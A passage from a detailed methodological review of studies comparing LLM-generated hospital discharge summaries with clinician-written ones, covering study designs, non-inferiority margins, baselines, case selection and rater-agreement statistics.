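Between the first and second rounds, the share of drafts that doctors refused fell by 29 percentage points, while the share they would sign unchanged barely moved. The team had improved the prompt and removed some unhelpful notes from the input, and both changes may have helped. But it had also added the middle answer, so a doctor who refused a draft in the first round because of one wrong date could accept the same draft in the second. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from better drafts and how much from the added answer.

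Carenzo and colleagues say they added the middle answer because a real tool would let doctors make small edits. That is a fair reason for a draft, which a clinician will correct, but it applies less well to a clinician-written summary, which had already gone out and was not going to be edited.

In the main study the headline figure combines "yes" with "yes, with minor changes", and very different results could lie behind the same totals. In this invented example, the totals match the published 92% and 70%:

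| | Sign as it stands | Sign after minor changes | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM drafts | 30% | 62% | 8% |
| Clinician-written summaries | 50% | 20% | 30% |

With these figures, a hospital would do better using drafts than clinicians' summaries if a doctor always edited the drafts, but worse if nobody did. So the 92% is not the share of drafts that a hospital could send out unread. The smaller study suggests that share could be much lower, since doctors would have signed the unedited draft in only three of its nine test cases.

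"Minor" describes the size of an edit, but a small edit can correct a serious error. In the invented case of Mrs Hale, the inaccurate summary asks the GP to repeat a kidney test in one month instead of one week. Correcting this means changing one word, so a rater could reasonably call the edit minor and approve the summary, although the error is the most dangerous thing in it.

The London figures suggest that doctors often judged drafts fit to sign despite potential harm in the plan. They refused to sign about 8% of the drafts but gave 26.8% of all drafts a score of 3 or more for potential harm in the plan. Even if every refused draft had such a score, about 19% of the drafts, or some 120, had the same score and were still judged fit to sign with at most minor changes. The same calculation for the clinicians' summaries gives at least 21%. In the nine test cases, doctors would have signed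 eight drafts but judged the plan accurate in only seven, so they would have signed at least one draft with an inaccurate plan.

These verdicts make sense if the doctor who signs also fixes the error. In a study, a rater is looking for errors and has the record open. Carenzo and colleagues found that judging one case took about ten minutes. A resident with several patients to send home is unlikely to spend that long checking each draft, especially when the draft is meant to save time. The share of summaries that a rater would sign is therefore probably higher than the share that would be safe after a hurried sign-off in practice.

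The raters in the main study also judged each stay from its record, which can lead them to rate a summary too high or too low. In 3 of the 9 test cases in the smaller study, and 9 of 37 in its second round, the doctors reported that they would need to ask the treating team because the notes did not contain enough information. A rater who did not treat the patient may miss such a gap and approve a draft that the treating doctor would have corrected.

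Checking summaries against the record can also count against clinicians. Ando and colleagues, cited by Carenzo and colleagues, found that 39% of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the EHR, some of it from the clinician's memory. Raters may mark such true statements as errors, mainly in the clinicians' summaries. This favours the model, but nobody knows how much of the 22-point gap it explains.

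GPs did not rate the summaries, though they are the people who have to act on them. Residents helped to write the prompt, so it is likely to produce the kind of summary residents like, and the raters were also doctors who write discharge summaries. A GP may want something else, such as a two-line list of tasks at the top, and may care less about a well-told account of the admission. A hospital doctor's willingness to sign a summary shows that they find it respectable, but it is weaker evidence that a GP can use it.

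Imperial's researchers accept much of this. They acknowledge that some drafts contained incorrect information and that clinicians need to review them before accepting them. They present the tool as a source of first drafts, with the clinician responsible for the final text, and next plan to study whether GPs find the summaries useful and easy to work with. They also argue that testing on past records is the safe way to start, before a tool is used in patient care.

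That last argument is a good one, because a retrospective study can find a bad tool without hurting anybody, and this one gives no reason to stop. But the promise of human review doesn't fill the gap in the evidence, because the raters scored the drafts before any doctor had edited them. Imperial's headline that doctors were more likely to approve "AI-assisted summaries" obscures this, because it suggests that a clinician and a model wrote them together.

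### The Dutch studies

Schoonbeek and colleagues (2025) called *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries* a "cross-sectional non-inferiority validation study". At a large Dutch academic hospital, 42 doctors wrote summaries of 50 patient records, and an LLM built into the EHR summarised the same records. Ten other doctors, who did not know the source of each summary, scored both versions on five-point scales for completeness, correctness and conciseness, the three primary outcomes.

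These texts were general summaries of a patient's record, not discharge summaries. A general summary does not have to tell a GP which results are pending or who should chase them, and errors in the plan cause much of the harm from faulty discharge summaries. The doctors also wrote their versions for the study, so the comparison is not with summaries written in routine practice.

In their abstract, Schoonbeek and colleagues name a non-inferiority design but give no margin, and they report p-values for a difference. Completeness and correctness did not differ significantly. The model's summaries were less concise, averaging 3.0 against 3.5 (p = 0.001). Overall scores were 3.4 against 3.3 (p = 0.373). Schoonbeek and colleagues conclude that the model's summaries were "comparable" in completeness and correctness.

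Working back from the p-value gives a rough 95% interval of 0.2 to 0.8 points for the model's loss on conciseness. With a margin of half a point on every scale, the model would have failed on conciseness, one of its three primary outcomes. It does better on the overall score. If the reported averages are exact, the interval rules out a loss of more than about a third of a point, whichever kind of summary had the higher average. But both averages are rounded to one decimal place, and with a gap as small as 0.1, rounding alone could nearly double that figure.

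The loss of conciseness is probably the easiest to accept, but without non-inferiority margins the reader has to decide afterwards which results were good enough.

Schoonbeek and colleagues also report that 57% of evaluators preferred the model's summaries. There were ten evaluators, so this can't be a share of people and is presumably a share of individual judgements. A slight majority is weak evidence of a preference, particularly if the same ten readers each judged many cases.

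The Dutch doctors took an average of seven minutes to write a summary and the model took 15.7 seconds, about 27 times faster. But the model's time does not include checking the draft, which somebody still has to do. London doctors needed ten minutes to evaluate a draft, including form-filling, which is longer than the Dutch doctors took to write a summary.

Mehri and colleagues, whose team included Schoonbeek, later compared 292 pairs of actual discharge summaries at the university hospital in Groningen. They hypothesised that the model's summaries would be "clinically equivalent", and came closer than most to setting a margin because they defined in advance how to interpret differences in score. On the total score, which runs from 3 to 15, a difference of less than 2 points counted as equivalent, 2 to 4 points as moderate, and 4 or more as large. On a single scale, only a difference of 0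 counted as equivalent, and 1 to 2 points as moderate.

A total difference of exactly 4 points falls in both the moderate and the large band. A draft that scores one point lower than the clinician's summary on completeness and the same on everything else has a moderate disadvantage on the completeness scale but is equivalent on the total score. The bands also apply to individual pairs of summaries and don't limit how much worse the drafts can score on average. Mehri and colleagues tested only for a difference, and found no significant difference in the total score (p = 0.34).

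Their study did include a question much like the London one. Two raters read each summary and answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" Both raters trusted the clinician's version in 279 of the 292 cases (95.5%) and the model's version in 249 (85.3%). If the researchers had made trust their main outcome and set a 10-point margin, the model's drafts would have failed, because the observed gap alone is slightly larger than that. In London, the drafts were 22 points ahead.

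The two questions differ. The Dutch raters could not answer "yes, with minor changes", and a summary needed two people's approval to pass. This stricter test may explain why the Dutch drafts did somewhat worse than the London ones, at 85% against 92%. It can't explain the results for the clinicians' summaries, which passed the Dutch test 95.5% of the time, while London's raters refused to sign 30% of the summaries that their own hospitals' doctors had written. Most of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from the ratings of the clinicians' summaries.

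## The cases and the clinician-written summaries used as the baseline

How hard the clinicians' summaries are to match depends on who wrote them, how much time the writers had, whether they had treated the patient, whether they knew someone would grade the summaries, and which patients the researchers picked.

### Routine summaries and summaries written for a study

A hospital considering a drafting tool mostly wants to know whether it would improve on the summaries GPs receive now. Routine summaries are the right baseline for that question, and the main London study used them. But doctors often write them in poor conditions. At Basildon Hospital in England, the backlog of children's discharge letters reached 505 in September 2025, and staff had completed only 46.5% of letters within 24 hours over the previous four months, according to *The Discharge Dilemma*. A doctor who gets to a letter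 weeks late has probably forgotten most of what the notes leave out.

Deadlines for discharge summaries help only partly. *Bridging Inpatient and Outpatient Care* (Foad, Lippert and Lippert, 2026) describes six Canadian hospital teams that set a goal of completing summaries within 48 hours. On-time completion rose from 62% to 75% in a year, but quality varied, and there were concerns about leaving the writing to less experienced trainees.

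Doctors who write summaries for a study have more time and expect to be graded, but they have usually never met the patient. In the Korean emergency-department study that JUCM summarised, six physicians each wrote notes on the same 50 cases, 300 notes in total, so most of the six had presumably not treated any given patient. Their notes averaged 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, against 4.34 for the unedited LLM drafts, so summaries written for a study are not necessarily a strong baseline.

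In *Transforming healthcare documentation*, Clough, Sparkes and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 mock cases, had five junior doctors summarise five each, and gave the same cases to ChatGPT. Because the patients were invented, the doctors knew nothing about them that wasn't on the page. This is a fair test of writing, but it barely tests the search through scattered notes that takes up much of the work on a real ward.

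| Baseline | What flatters the model | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine summary by the treating team | The writer was short of time, and raters may mark true but unrecorded facts as errors | The writer may remember things that the notes lack |
| Summary written for a study from real notes | The writer had probably never met the patient | The writer had time and expected a grade |
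| Summary written for a study from an invented case | The input is short and complete | The writer had time, and had nothing to search for |

Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, used routine reports from 120 consecutive stays at a Spanish hospital. Ten primary care doctors gave unedited drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an average of 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30. The raters knew which reports were AI drafts, and some of the researchers work for the company that built the tool, so there is some reason to doubt the size of the difference.

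The drafts' lead over the physicians' summaries was largest on family history, the order of diagnoses and the list of secondary diagnoses, all of which a doctor in a hurry can easily skimp on. The physicians did better only on allergies, because the drafts tended to use stock phrases that left it unclear whether anybody had checked.

A better form might deliver some of the same gain. Foad and colleagues also describe a UK hospital where a ten-point template raised compliance from 55% to 97% in seven months. The Spanish physicians already had a template, so a form alone does not always work. Still, a model that beats a hospital's existing summaries may not beat the ones its clinicians would write with a better form, which is a cheaper fix.

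### How good routine summaries are

*Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) reports clinicians' grades for 1,876 summaries written at Salford Royal Hospital in England between 2017 and 2021. More than twenty reviewers graded three sections of each summary as "poor", "good" or "perfect". The paper merges the lower two grades, so its results don't distinguish a slightly unclear section from a useless one. Nobody measured how well the reviewers agreed. The hospital was running a programme of teaching, audit and feedback on its summaries at the time, so hospitals without one probably do worse.

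Two smaller audits used checklists. Hamiedah, Khamash and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Audit of Electronic Discharge Summary Completeness and Safety Netting*, checked 100 surgical summaries at a military hospital in Jordan. The undated *Audit to Improve Discharge Summaries as per RCP Checklist* comes from geriatric medicine in the UK, and its percentages suggest a sample of about 38.

| Audit | Item | Share of summaries |
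|---|---|---|
| Hudson and colleagues | Actions for the GP graded "perfect" | 69.5% |
| | Medication changes graded "perfect" | 90.3% |
| | Advice for patients and carers graded "perfect" | 59.7% |
| Hamiedah and colleagues | Final diagnosis present | 51% |
| | Outpatient medications present | 61% |
| | Significant results present | 27% |
| | Pending histopathology (tissue analysis) present | 0% |
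| *Audit to Improve Discharge Summaries as per RCP Checklist* | Primary diagnosis present | 73.7% |
| | Secondary diagnosis present | 47.4% |
| | Reasons for medication changes present | 34.2% |
| | Clear what the GP should do | 52.6% |

The audits disagree most about medication, but they apply different standards, and a list of changes can be clear without giving the reasons for them. Not every operation produces tissue to analyse, so the figure for pending histopathology should be below 100%, but zero across 100 surgical patients is hard to excuse.

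Measured completeness also depends on the checker. In *CareTransition-Audit*, eleven LLMs checked the same 50 American summaries against 46 questions, and the average completeness they reported ranged from 54.9% to 74.2%. The best model agreed only moderately with clinicians (a kappa of 0.496, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

These figures make London's 70% sign-off rate for clinicians' summaries look believable. Groningen's 95.5% is more surprising, but that study looked at the hospital course, and the items auditors find missing mostly belong in other sections. Comparing hospital-course narratives can therefore miss the weakest parts of clinicians' summaries, and may never test the model on those parts.

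Small samples of routine summaries are also unreliable. Salford's clinicians graded about 47 a month. If 70% of GP actions are truly "perfect", a sample of 47 will usually give a figure between 57% and 83%. When Hudson and colleagues trained a model to imitate the clinicians' grades and ran it on 1,000 summaries a month, an apparent dip in quality at the end of 2019 disappeared. A comparison with 50 clinician-written summaries could have a baseline that is too low for the same reason.

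### What the discharging doctor knows

Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?*, traced 772 short segments from 24 Japanese discharge summaries back to their sources. Of these segments, 39% did not come from the notes of the current stay. Within that 39%, 43% came from the patient's older records and 18% from referral letters, so a tool that could read those documents could recover well over half of the missing segments.

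Another 11% came from the doctor's memory or reasoning rather than from any document, and included plans for after discharge and remarks such as "able to eat". This material makes up only about 4% of a whole summary, but nearly one in ten segments in the account of the hospital stay. Diagnoses and statements of probability were especially likely to have no source in the notes.

Doctors' feedback on the Stanford drafts described similar gaps. TechTarget reports that the missing content was mostly plans for stable chronic conditions, doubt about the diagnosis, and emphasis on details the draft mentioned only in passing. A doctor on the team may know that nobody fully believed the working diagnosis, even though every note repeats it.

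The record can also contain things the doctor doesn't know. The review *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* cites Roy and colleagues, who found that 41% of patients went home with at least one test result outstanding and that more than 60% of the discharging doctors were unaware of these results. A tool with access to the list of open orders could do better than the doctor here, but one that reads only notes, like the tool in Groningen, would probably miss the same results.

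### Separating supported from unsupported content

Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much of a doctor's summary a model could have known. They took 200 stays from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital. Two open models wrote a summary of each stay from the notes: Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, and Med42-v2-70B, a medical one. Another model, GPT-OSS 120B, then compared these drafts with the doctors' own summaries in three steps:

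1. **Atomic facts.** It split each summary into single claims that make sense alone. "We stopped ramipril and gave fluids" becomes two facts.
2. **Evidence check.** It looked for each fact in the notes that the models had received. Every meaningful detail had to be there, and a fact that was merely plausible did not count.
3. **Matching.** It checked whether each of the doctor's facts appeared in the draft, and whether each of the draft's facts appeared in the doctor's summary.

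| | Doctors | Llama | Med42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the 200 summaries | 33,522 | 10,417 | 11,900 |
| Supported by the notes | 18.8% | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| No support found | 81.2% | 34.6% | 36.5% |
| Doctors' supported facts that the draft also contained | | 33% | 43% |
| Doctors' unsupported facts that the draft also contained | | 2% | 2% |

A draft that captured every fact the doctor had taken from the notes would still contain less than a fifth of the facts in the doctor's summary. Llama's drafts contained about 8% of all the facts in the doctors' summaries and 33% of those that were in the notes. The second figure is a fairer measure, but it is still poor. Both models left out most of the facts that doctors had taken from the notes, though the count gives trivial and vital facts equal weight.

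Dua and colleagues turn the matches into an overlap score, M ÷ (R + G − M). R is the number of facts in the doctor's summary, G is the number in the draft, and M is the average of the matches counted in each direction. The score is 0 if the two summaries share nothing and 1 if they agree completely. For Llama's supported facts, M is (2,091 + 3,240) ÷ 2, or 2,665.5, so the score is 2,665.5 ÷ (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or about 0.26. For unsupported facts, the average score per stay was only 0.03. Drafts' scores on supported and unsupported facts were weakly correlated (0.22).

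ROUGE-L, a common automatic score for how much wording a text shares with a reference, correlated much more strongly with agreement on unsupported facts than with agreement on supported ones (0.49 versus 0.10 for Llama). Ranking models by ROUGE-L may therefore favor those that best guess what the doctor knew.

The 18.8% supported share is probably too low for a modern hospital. The models received no laboratory results or medication orders, although a discharge medication list alone can contain dozens of facts. Doctors' notes are also scarce in MIMIC-III. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, found that nursing, radiology and ECG notes made up most of their selection from it. The notes from 86 of the 200 stays were too long for the models' input, so Dua and colleagues cut the latest ones, which are the most likely to contain the discharge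 plan. That cut does not explain the low share, because the share was even lower, at 14.3%, among the 114 stays whose notes fit.

The automatic scoring seems accurate enough to detect a difference this large. Five clinicians checked 20 of the evidence verdicts and agreed with 19. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked 797 and agreed with 88%, but it found support for 14% of the facts the scoring had marked as unsupported. Correcting for Claude's disagreements would raise the share of the doctors' facts counted as supported from about 19% to about 28%, still less than half the models' share. Ando and colleagues reported a much higher share, 61%, but they used ordinary internal-medicine notes and a looser test that accepted paraphrases and easy inferences.

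Both kinds of mis-scoring can occur with the summaries for Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia. Her doctor's summary mentions a phone call from her daughter about dizzy spells, which was not recorded in the notes. The model's draft leaves out the call but includes a normal chest X-ray from the day-four notes, which the doctor thought too minor to mention.

| Statement | In the notes? | Judged against the doctor's summary | Judged against the notes |
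|---|---|---|---|
| "We stopped ramipril" (both texts) | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| "Her daughter reports dizzy spells" (doctor only) | No | The draft has an omission | The doctor has a hallucination |
| "Chest X-ray on day four was normal" (draft only) | Yes | The draft has an unsupported addition | Correct |

All three statements are true. If a study treats the doctor's summary as the correct answer, a draft that is faithful to the notes will look incomplete, and possibly partly made up. If raters have only the notes, as in most of the comparisons with human raters, the doctor's true statements will look made up. Researchers could reduce both problems by asking the treating doctor about each statement the notes don't support, or by counting such statements separately, as Dua and colleagues do.

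### Which patients the studies leave out

Many studies select stays that are convenient to summarise. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covers 100 randomly selected stays of three to six days on general medical wards at the University of California, San Francisco. Rodrigues and Lopes dropped every stay whose notes exceeded 7,600 tokens, which cut their data from 47,006 stays to 21,339. Carenzo and colleagues point out that other teams included only patients with particular conditions or only emergency-department visits.

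Short stays are easier for both the model and the doctor to summarize, so it isn't obvious which of them benefits more when long stays are left out. After a six-week stay involving four specialist teams, a model may confuse the order of events, and the resident who writes the summary may have joined the ward only days earlier. Patients with long stays are also those whose GPs most need a good summary, and results from stays of a few days don't show how models and doctors compare for them.

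Excluding failures more clearly favours the model. Dua and colleagues sampled only from stays for which both models had produced a complete output. That suits a study of the content of summaries, but in a trial of a tool it would overstate the model's performance. Suppose the tool produces nothing usable for 5% of stays, and 90% of its other drafts are acceptable, the same rate as for clinicians. The two are equal if the failures are left out, but counting them lowers the model's rate to 85.5%, which is 4.5 points below the clinicians' and almost outside a 5-point margin. The failures may not be random either. The content filter that refused "violent" notes in London would probably have refused more often for patients who had been assaulted.

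Study samples consist almost entirely of intensive-care patients or include very few of them. MIMIC-III contains notes on intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012, whereas most comparisons with human raters use patients from ordinary wards. The Spanish study is better than most in this respect because it took consecutive patients from nine departments and its tool can process intensive-care reports. But it had only 120 patients, or about 13 per department.

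Most of these samples also come from a single hospital. In Ando and colleagues' data, the share of summary content that came from outside the notes for the current stay ranged from 23% at one hospital to 60% at another. A model could match the doctors at the first hospital and fall well short at the second only because doctors there write less down during the stay.

### Which models the studies tested

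The smaller London study used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and the main one used GPT-4o mini. The Stanford pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and other evaluations used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All of these are older and weaker than the models now in use. No published comparison appears to have tested discharge summaries written by a model released in 2026. Dua and colleagues used one such model, Claude Opus 4.6, but only to check their scoring.

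Some of the reported weaknesses are out of date, so an older model's poor result is weak evidence against newer models. The models that Dua and colleagues tested were all limited to 8,192 tokens, but the longest set of notes in their sample had 133,640. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Rodrigues and Lopes tested, could take in a million.

A good result is more likely to hold for a stronger model. If GPT-4o mini's drafts won more approval than London's routine summaries, a stronger model with the same notes and instructions would very probably do so too. A hospital should still check, because a new model may write at a different length or leave out different things, which the older study would not show.

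Better models alone will not close the gap between the notes and what the doctor knows. A model could read older records and referral letters if the hospital supplied them, and could ask the doctor about missing information, but the studies so far have tested drafts that a model wrote without asking anyone.

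## Rating completeness, correctness and conciseness

Many comparisons have clinicians read a model's draft and a clinician's summary and score each for completeness, correctness and conciseness, usually on a Likert scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The method is cheap, and doctors need little training to use it. But raters may have no way to check a text against the patient's record, and they tend to give most texts a 4 or a 5.

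### Where the three ratings come from

The Groningen researchers took their definitions from Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) at Stanford. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, compared GPT-4 with medical experts. Ten physicians read pairs of summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions or progress notes without knowing who had written which. They judged which summary captured the important information more completely, which contained less false information, and which contained less unimportant information.

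The physicians found the two summaries equivalent in 45% of cases, preferred the model's in 36% and the expert's in 19%. Van Veen and colleagues call the 45% "non-inferior", but they set no margin, so the word means only that a reader saw no difference.

None of these texts was a discharge summary. The experts' summaries averaged between 14 and 44 tokens depending on the task, and the longest type of source, the progress note, averaged about 1,000. Some London stays had more than 128,000 tokens of notes. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Stanford design supports the claim that models outperform experts. The claim seems reasonable for short texts, but it is little evidence of how well models condense the notes from a three-week stay.

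Two small comparisons from 2024 used invented patients. In Clough and colleagues' study, general practitioners found all 25 of ChatGPT's summaries acceptable, and 23 (92%) of the junior doctors' 25. Tung, Gill and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models*, tested letters discharging patients from a urology outpatient clinic. For each of five cases, GPT-4 wrote one letter and junior clinicians wrote two. Five senior primary care physicians scored all 15 letters.

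GPT-4 scored higher on information (4.32 against 3.70, p = 0.03), and the other five items showed no significant difference. Tung and colleagues conclude that the letters had "equivalent quality", but their data are too limited to show that. On conciseness the averages were 3.60 and 3.64, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +0.5 points. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 scores as independent when they all come from five invented patients. GPT-4's letters also averaged 276 words and the clinicians' 155, so its higher information score may largely reflect length.

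### The Groningen comparison

Mehri and colleagues used real stays and far more of them (292), with unedited drafts from GPT-4o. Four junior and four senior clinicians shared the rating. Two scored each pair of summaries, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half of scores in brackets.

| Rating | Clinician-written | Unedited drafts | p-value |
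|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5.0 (4.5–5.0) | 4.5 (4.0–5.0) | Below 0.001 |
| Correctness | 5.0 (4.6–5.0) | 5.0 (4.5–5.0) | 0.14 |
| Conciseness | 4.5 (4.0–5.0) | 5.0 (4.5–5.0) | Below 0.001 |
| Total (3 to 15) | 14.0 (13.0–15.0) | 14.0 (13.0–15.0) | 0.34 |

The LLM drafts scored half a point lower than the clinicians' summaries on completeness and half a point higher on conciseness, so the totals were equal. The drafts averaged 124 words, against 204 for the clinicians' summaries. In Tung and colleagues' study in Singapore, GPT-4's letters were longer than the clinicians' and scored higher on information. Length doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4 also scored higher on completeness at Stanford with summaries about as long as the experts'. Still, a hospital that wants fuller drafts should probably start by asking the model for longer ones.

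Mehri and colleagues counted totals within a 2-point band as equivalent, which is generous for these data. Half of all the totals lay between 13 and 15, so summaries of two patients picked at random would often count as equivalent too.

The comparison of individual pairs is more informative. The draft scored lower than the clinician's summary on completeness in 8.2% of pairs and higher in 3.4%. On conciseness it scored lower in 2.7% and higher in 7.9%. (Mehri and colleagues also write that only 0.3% of drafts scored lower on completeness. That figure presumably refers to large differences of 3 points or more, because it contradicts their other numbers otherwise.)

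Twenty drafts, or 6.8%, scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of them lacked the clinical course, nine the management plan, seven some of the diagnostic tests, and five each the diagnosis, the treatment or the medication. A hospital course that leaves out the clinical course is close to useless, yet the medians do not reveal these drafts. At the same rate, doctors at a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would have to catch about 1,400 of them annually. Mehri and colleagues did not run the same analysis on the clinicians' summaries, so we don't know how many of those were as bad.

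The choice of cases may have favoured the clinicians. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, but only 300 had a finalised letter. Doctors may finish letters sooner for simple stays, or those who finish promptly may be more careful. Mehri and colleagues could not compare the 300 with the rest. They also dropped six cases because the tool failed to produce a draft. Counting those six as failures lowers the share of drafts that both raters trusted from 85.3% to 83.6%.

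GPT-4o did better in *Towards Inpatient Discharge Summary Automation via Large Language Models*, in which internal medicine faculty compared its discharge summaries with those doctors had written. They rated the model's significantly higher for quality and for readability and conciseness, and "comparable" for factuality and completeness. The prompt, the notes supplied and the standard of the doctors' summaries may all have differed from those in Groningen.

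### How large the trust gap is

The 10-point gap in trust between the clinicians' summaries and the drafts in Groningen is based only on summaries that both raters trusted. Of the drafts, 34 were rejected by one rater and nine by both, compared with 13 and none of the clinicians' summaries.

| A summary's score is | Clinician-written | Unedited drafts | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap | Passes a 10-point margin? |
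|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted by both raters | 95.5% | 85.3% | 10.3 | 5.4 to 15.2 | No |
| Share of single votes for trust | 97.8% | 91.1% | 6.7 | 3.7 to 9.6 | Yes |
| Trusted by at least one rater | 100% | 96.9% | 3.1 | 1.1 to 5.1 | Yes |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts. Mehri and colleagues do not report how often both summaries of the same stay lost a vote, so the calculation assumes this never happened, which gives the widest possible intervals.

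With a 5-point margin, the drafts fail under every counting rule, though only narrowly when one trusting rater is enough. With a 10-point margin, the result depends on the counting rule. The share of single votes seems closest to practice, because one GP usually reads the summary without a second opinion. By that measure, the drafts lost four times as many votes as the clinicians' summaries, 52 against 13. All three intervals lie above zero, so the drafts were significantly worse on trust, even though the totals were equal.

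Mehri and colleagues offer a milder explanation. The tool was not yet in routine use, so raters who recognised the model's style may have trusted it less. This is possible, but the large gaps in 20 of the drafts would also have lost the model many votes.

### Scores at the top of the scale

Mehri and colleagues acknowledge a ceiling effect, meaning that ratings were so close to the top of the scale that real differences could not show. At least half of the clinicians' summaries received the maximum score of 5 for completeness. No draft could score higher than these, and a clinician's summary with a small gap could score the same as one with none.

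A ceiling effect, like careless rating, shrinks the gap in ratings and so tends to make non-inferiority easier to claim. The raters in Singapore used more of the scale, with average ratings from 3.6 to 4.4 and standard deviations of about 1 point.

The comparative questions at Stanford largely avoid the problem, because a reader who would give both summaries a 5 can still say which one is more complete. Groningen's raters judged the same three qualities but scored each summary separately, so their ratings lack this advantage.

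### What agreement between raters shows

If two raters give a summary the same score, the score is more believable, unless they give nearly everything that score. Statistics of agreement therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which is estimated from how often each rater uses each score. If both raters give almost every summary a 5, chance agreement is close to 1, and kappa can be near 0 even when their scores nearly always match.

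Gwet's AC2 uses a much lower figure for chance agreement when scores bunch together, and counts near misses as partial agreement. Mehri and colleagues chose it because their scores were skewed. For total scores, they report an AC2 of 0.87 for the drafts and 0.85 for the clinicians' summaries, which they take as support for their results' reliability.

An invented example shows why Groningen's AC2 is weak support. Two raters score 100 summaries without reading them, each giving a 5 to 90 summaries at random and a 4 to the other ten. On average, both give a 5 to 81 summaries, both give a 4 to one, and they differ by a point on 18. With three quarters of full credit for a one-point difference, observed agreement is 0.82 + (0.18 × 0.75), or 0.955. Chance agreement under AC2 is 0.75 × [(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9)], or 0.135. AC2 is therefore (0.955 − 0.135) ÷ (1 − 0.135), or 0.95, which is higher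 than Groningen's, while kappa would be 0.

The trust votes make the same point with real data. A kappa based on the pooled votes and Gwet's coefficient for yes-or-no answers give very different pictures:

| Trust votes on | Raters gave the same answer | Kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited drafts | 88.4% | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Clinician-written summaries | 95.5% | −0.02 | 0.95 |

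The raters agreed that most summaries were fine but barely agreed on which ones were not. Of the 43 drafts that at least one rater distrusted, both distrusted only nine. Both coefficients are correct, but a hospital wants raters who can identify the bad summaries, and a high AC2 does not show that they can.

Agreement on the three ratings was lowest, at 0.74, for the completeness of the drafts, which was also the rating on which the drafts did worst. Mehri and colleagues report an AC2 of 0.88 for the completeness of the clinicians' summaries, with an interval of 0.92 to 0.96. This must be a misprint, because the interval excludes the estimate.

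Of the 20 earlier studies in the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues that used human raters, only four gave a figure for agreement between raters, and 14 did not blind their raters.

### What the raters could see

The raters in the Groningen study had no access to the patients' records. Mehri and colleagues defend this by arguing that GPs often read summaries without the record too. That supports having such raters judge whether a summary is clear and usable, but it is a poor argument for having them judge correctness, because without the record they can catch an error only if it looks implausible or if the two summaries contradict each other.

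One of the faulty summaries of Mrs Hale, the invented patient with pneumonia, mentions a CT scan that never took place. A rater who sees this summary next to the doctor's version cannot tell whether the model invented the scan or the doctor left it out. The rater might even give the model's summary a higher score for completeness. If both summaries omit that her doctors stopped ramipril, the rater will not notice.

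Mehri and colleagues report that the raters identified no hallucinations. They had asked the raters to look out for hallucinations, but relied on free-text comments instead of a separate score. This means that no draft contained anything the raters could recognise as invented without the record. Even if the raters had missed nothing, zero cases in 292 drafts would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%, or 200 drafts a year at the hospital with 20,000 discharges.

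Blinding was probably imperfect as well. The model's drafts ran from 68 to 176 words and the clinicians' summaries from 40 to 966, so a rater could be sure that a doctor had written a 500-word summary. Each rater read 73 pairs, enough to learn the pattern. In earlier work by the same group, clinicians identified the model's summaries in most cases, though they trusted these about as much as the doctors' own.

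In the Singapore study, grammar could have helped the panel identify the letters written by GPT-4. Those letters had no grammatical errors, while the junior clinicians averaged 1.7 per letter. Tung and colleagues did not tell the panel that a model had written any of the letters, which probably made the raters less likely to guess, but they did not check whether anyone had.

Raters who think they recognise the model can also be wrong. At Stanford, a reader attributed an invented urinary tract infection to the model, but the medical expert had written that summary. Van Veen and colleagues had standardised the capitalisation, punctuation and line breaks of all the summaries to hide differences in formatting. Researchers could also match the summaries' lengths, ask raters to guess who wrote each one, and check whether the scores follow the guesses.

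### Longer instruments

Some studies rate more than three qualities. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, by Small and colleagues at NYU, sets a standard of four Cs, which are complete, concise, cohesive and confabulation-free. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians scored generated notes on nine qualities, including thoroughness, accuracy and freedom from hallucinations, for a total between 9 and 45. A note with the lowest mark for hallucinations and full marks for everything else still gets 41, so adding up more ratings can make a serious fault harder to notice.

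*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* describes PDSQI-9, an instrument that covers, among other things, accuracy, organisation, succinctness, synthesis, whether a summary cites its sources and whether it avoids stigmatising language. Staff of Epic, the company behind the Groningen tool, co-wrote the paper. The instrument would need changes before anyone used it to compare models with clinicians, because doctors do not normally cite the notes in a discharge summary and would lose marks for leaving out citations that nobody asks them for.

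### Why shared wording cannot settle the question

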